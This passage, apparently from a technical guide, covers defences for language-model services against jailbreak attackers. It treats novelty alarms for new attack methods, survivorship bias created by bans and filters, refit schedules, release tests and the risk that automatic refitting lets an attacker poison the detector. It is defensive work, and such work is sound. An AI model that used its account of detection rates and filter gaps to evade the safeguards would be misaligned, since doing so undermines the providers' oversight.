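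In tests with 11 attack methods, each treated in turn as new, this alarm detected the new method 46% of the time. A version that accumulated evidence over the whole sequence did so 65% of the time. Neither raised a false alarm in 1,835 sequences that each used a single known method, and both rarely raised one after a switch between known methods. New methods that resembled a known one were the hardest to detect. The test sequences contained only attack prompts, whereas a provider would first have to separate these from ordinary traffic.

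### How blocking changes the records

A defence also changes the data that the defender will use next. Suppose 900 of 1,000 attackers copy prompts from forums and 100 write their own. Each month the provider bans 80% of the remaining copiers and 20% of the remaining writers.

| | Copiers | Writers | Writers' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 900 | 100 | 10% |
| After one month | 180 | 80 | 31% |
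| After two months | 36 | 64 | 64% |

The writers' share rises more than sixfold even though no new writers have joined. A provider that fitted its model to the remaining attackers might conclude that attackers were becoming more skilled. If it used the latest share as the prior for newcomers, it would expect 64% of them to be writers when the true figure might still be 10%.

The provider can detect this problem by comparing newcomers with returning attackers, because bans haven't yet changed the mix of newcomers. It can also correct the shares by dividing the number of attackers left in each group by their chance of remaining. After one month, the 180 remaining copiers imply an original 900 (180/0.2), and the 80 remaining writers imply an original 100 (80/0.8). This correction needs good estimates of how often the provider catches each group, and those estimates omit the attackers it never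 catches.

Blocking individual requests leaves a similar gap in the data. If a filter stops a request before the language model answers, nobody learns whether it would have worked, so success rates cover only the requests that got past the filter. The provider can fill the gap by running a random sample of blocked requests on an isolated copy of the model and recording the results without sending them to anyone.

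The provider should keep blocked requests in its training data too. Otherwise, a filter that works against an old method will remove that method from the next training set, and the retrained filter may let it through again.

### When to refit the model

How often to refit depends on how fast each part of the model goes out of date and how quickly new data arrives. The intervals below are a reasonable starting point for a large service.

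| When | What to refit |
|---|---|
| Every week | The detector for known methods, using new and old requests, including blocked ones |
| After every 1,000 new attackers | Each type's share among newcomers |
| Every three months | Each type's success rate and behaviour, and the list of types itself |
| After a change to the defence or a confirmed new method | Every part that the change affects |

The weekly interval follows the results of Piet and colleagues, although in the final month of their data, monthly retraining did just as well when the detector had started with a full month of human labels. Yearly retraining is probably too slow. *DRIFT* (2026) reports that detectors for web addresses generated by malicious software got worse quickly when tested one or two years after their training data.

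Refitting the shares too often mostly adds noise. If experts' share of newcomers doubles from 1% to 2%, the expected number of experts among 1,000 newcomers rises from 10 to 20, an increase unlikely to be due to chance. Among 100 newcomers, the expected number rises from 1 to 2, and two or more experts would appear 26% of the time even if the share were still 1%.

A new version of the model needs testing before release. Sangfor's system releases a version only if its F1 score is at least 95% on the new threat and has fallen by no more than five points on any earlier threat. The provider should also reset the threshold for flagging requests, using recent harmless traffic. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) warns that a threshold set on a curated collection of harmless prompts may produce a very different false alarm rate with real users.

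Frequent automatic refitting also gives a manipulator more chances to influence the model and see the result. Ming and colleagues require a person to confirm each new threat before training begins, partly to make the system harder to poison. A provider could also limit how much any one attacker's records can change the model, and keep the previous version in case it needs to be restored.

### A cautious default

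Between refits, the provider needs a response that doesn't depend on the model's predictions. In security games, this can be the cautious Maximin plan, which at first did far better in the repeated poaching games than a plan based on a model fitted to a single round of attacks. A language model's operator could use the stricter filter in the same way.

Filtering every attacker as a precaution does more harm than good. In the invented population, doing nothing allows about 120 successes. Filtering all 1,000 attackers halves the successes to 60, but the filtering itself counts as the equivalent of another 200, for a total of 260. Filtering only from the third attempt affects just 100 attackers and gives a total of about 83. A real service would also have to count the burden on harmless users, which is another reason to restrict this precaution to cases where the model has clearly failed, such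 as when an attacker's record fits none of the types or refitting the model greatly changes the recommended response.

An alarm for new methods can also trigger the default. Qian and colleagues simulated using an existing filter and also sending every prompt after an alarm to a stricter review. Depending on the filter and the version of the alarm, this stopped a further 7 to 10% of the attacks that had originally succeeded, and sent an extra 8 to 16% of prompts to review. They assumed that the review always prevents a harmful answer. In their design the stricter review stays on once it has started, so a provider would need its own rule for ending it, such as waiting until a refitted model predicts the newest attackers' behaviour well.
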